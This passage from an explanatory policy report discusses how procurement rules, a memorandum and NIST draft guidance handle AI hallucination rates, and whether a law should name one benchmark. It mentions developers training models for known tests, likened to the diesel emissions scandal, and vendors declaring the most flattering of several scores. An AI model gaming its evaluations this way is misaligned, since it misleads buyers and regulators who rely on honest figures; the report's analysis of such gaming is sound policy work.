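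The memorandum doesn't name a hallucination benchmark or set a maximum rate. Two vendors could therefore meet the documentation requirement with cards that report different tests, such as Vectara's board and AA-Omniscience. A card with no hallucination rate might also be enough, since the basic requirement is only for documents.

The truth-seeking principle is hard to reduce to one figure because it combines two abilities that benchmarks often trade off against each other. A model that answers 90% of factual questions correctly and gives wrong answers to the rest does well on truthful answers but poorly on acknowledging uncertainty. A model that answers 40% correctly and declines the rest does the opposite. AA-Omniscience's published hallucination rate would be 100% for the first model and 0% for the second, while its net score would be 80 for the first and 40 for the second. To enforce the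 principle, an agency would have to decide how many correct answers it would give up to avoid a wrong one, which the order does not specify.

The memorandum's feedback requirement could be more useful than the cards, because user reports come from the agency's own work and show which errors matter there. The reports can't provide an error rate, though, because users report only the errors they notice and nobody counts the correct answers.

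### NIST's guidance on reporting

In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published draft guidance on the measurement itself, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. The draft covers setting the aim of an evaluation and choosing a benchmark to match, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. It recommends that evaluators document choices such as prompts, settings and the scoring method, which for a hallucination benchmark would include the judge. It also recommends that they report statistical uncertainty and avoid claims broader than the test supports.

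NIST's February report on statistical models distinguishes performance on a benchmark's own questions from performance on the wider set of similar ones. The insurer's tender also doesn't specify which of these it requires. Claude Opus 5.5's hallucination rate is below 10% on Vectara's exact articles but may not be on similar ones, so a rejected competitor could reasonably challenge the award.

Both documents are voluntary. Neither picks a hallucination benchmark, so two vendors could follow both documents fully and still publish figures that can't be compared. Unlike under the memorandum, though, a reader would have enough detail to see why the figures differ, and perhaps to rerun one vendor's test on the other's model. An agency could get this detail by making NIST's reporting practices a condition of the contract, without choosing a benchmark itself.

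### Should a rule name the test?

One argument for leaving the metric open is that buyers use models for different tasks. A hospital that wants summaries and a library that wants short factual answers need different tests, and a single required benchmark would rank models badly for one of them. For example, a law that required AA-Omniscience would steer the insurer towards Argon, the worst of its four bidders at summarizing documents.

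The other argument is that developers train for any test they know in advance. Davenport calls this "teaching to the test" and compares it with the diesel emissions scandal, in which carmakers effectively programmed cars to recognize the official test. Language examiners use unseen translations so that students can't prepare for the exact passage. Tests also become less useful over time, which is why Vectara and Artificial Analysis both replaced theirs. Laws change much more slowly, and drafting of the AI Act began before ChatGPT existed. If a law had required a hallucination rate below 5% on Vectara's old documents, models might still be qualifying under that test.

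The argument for fixing the metric is that it makes declared figures easier to compare and rules easier to enforce. Vendors who choose their own metric can run several tests and declare the most flattering result, as the four bidders could. A regulator can check whether a declared figure is true, much as Texas questioned the rate that Pieces advertised, but it has no grounds to object to a true figure from an easy test. The "appropriate" requirement is also hard to enforce without a common scale. If one recruitment tool provider declares 3% by its own method and another declares 12% by a stricter one, an inspector can't tell which to investigate first.

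Car safety suggests a compromise in which the law relies on a specific test while engineers keep changing its details. A seat belt standard can set the force that a clip must withstand and describe how to apply that force. British standards writers began discussing seat belts around 1955 and published a standard in 1960. In 1966, the law made belts that met the standard compulsory in the front seats of new cars. The standard had gone through several revisions by 1991, and an international regulation replaced it in 2002.

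The comparison is limited because a clip can't be trained on its test, and every car needs much the same clip. A standard for language models could set a separate test method for each common task, such as summarizing a supplied document. An independent body could supply the documents, keep them private and replace them regularly. Providers would then have comparable figures within a task and little test material to train on, but they would have to accept a score they couldn't fully check. The body could publish each set of documents and verdicts after retiring it, so that a provider with an unexpectedly bad result could see whether its system or the judge had made the mistakes.
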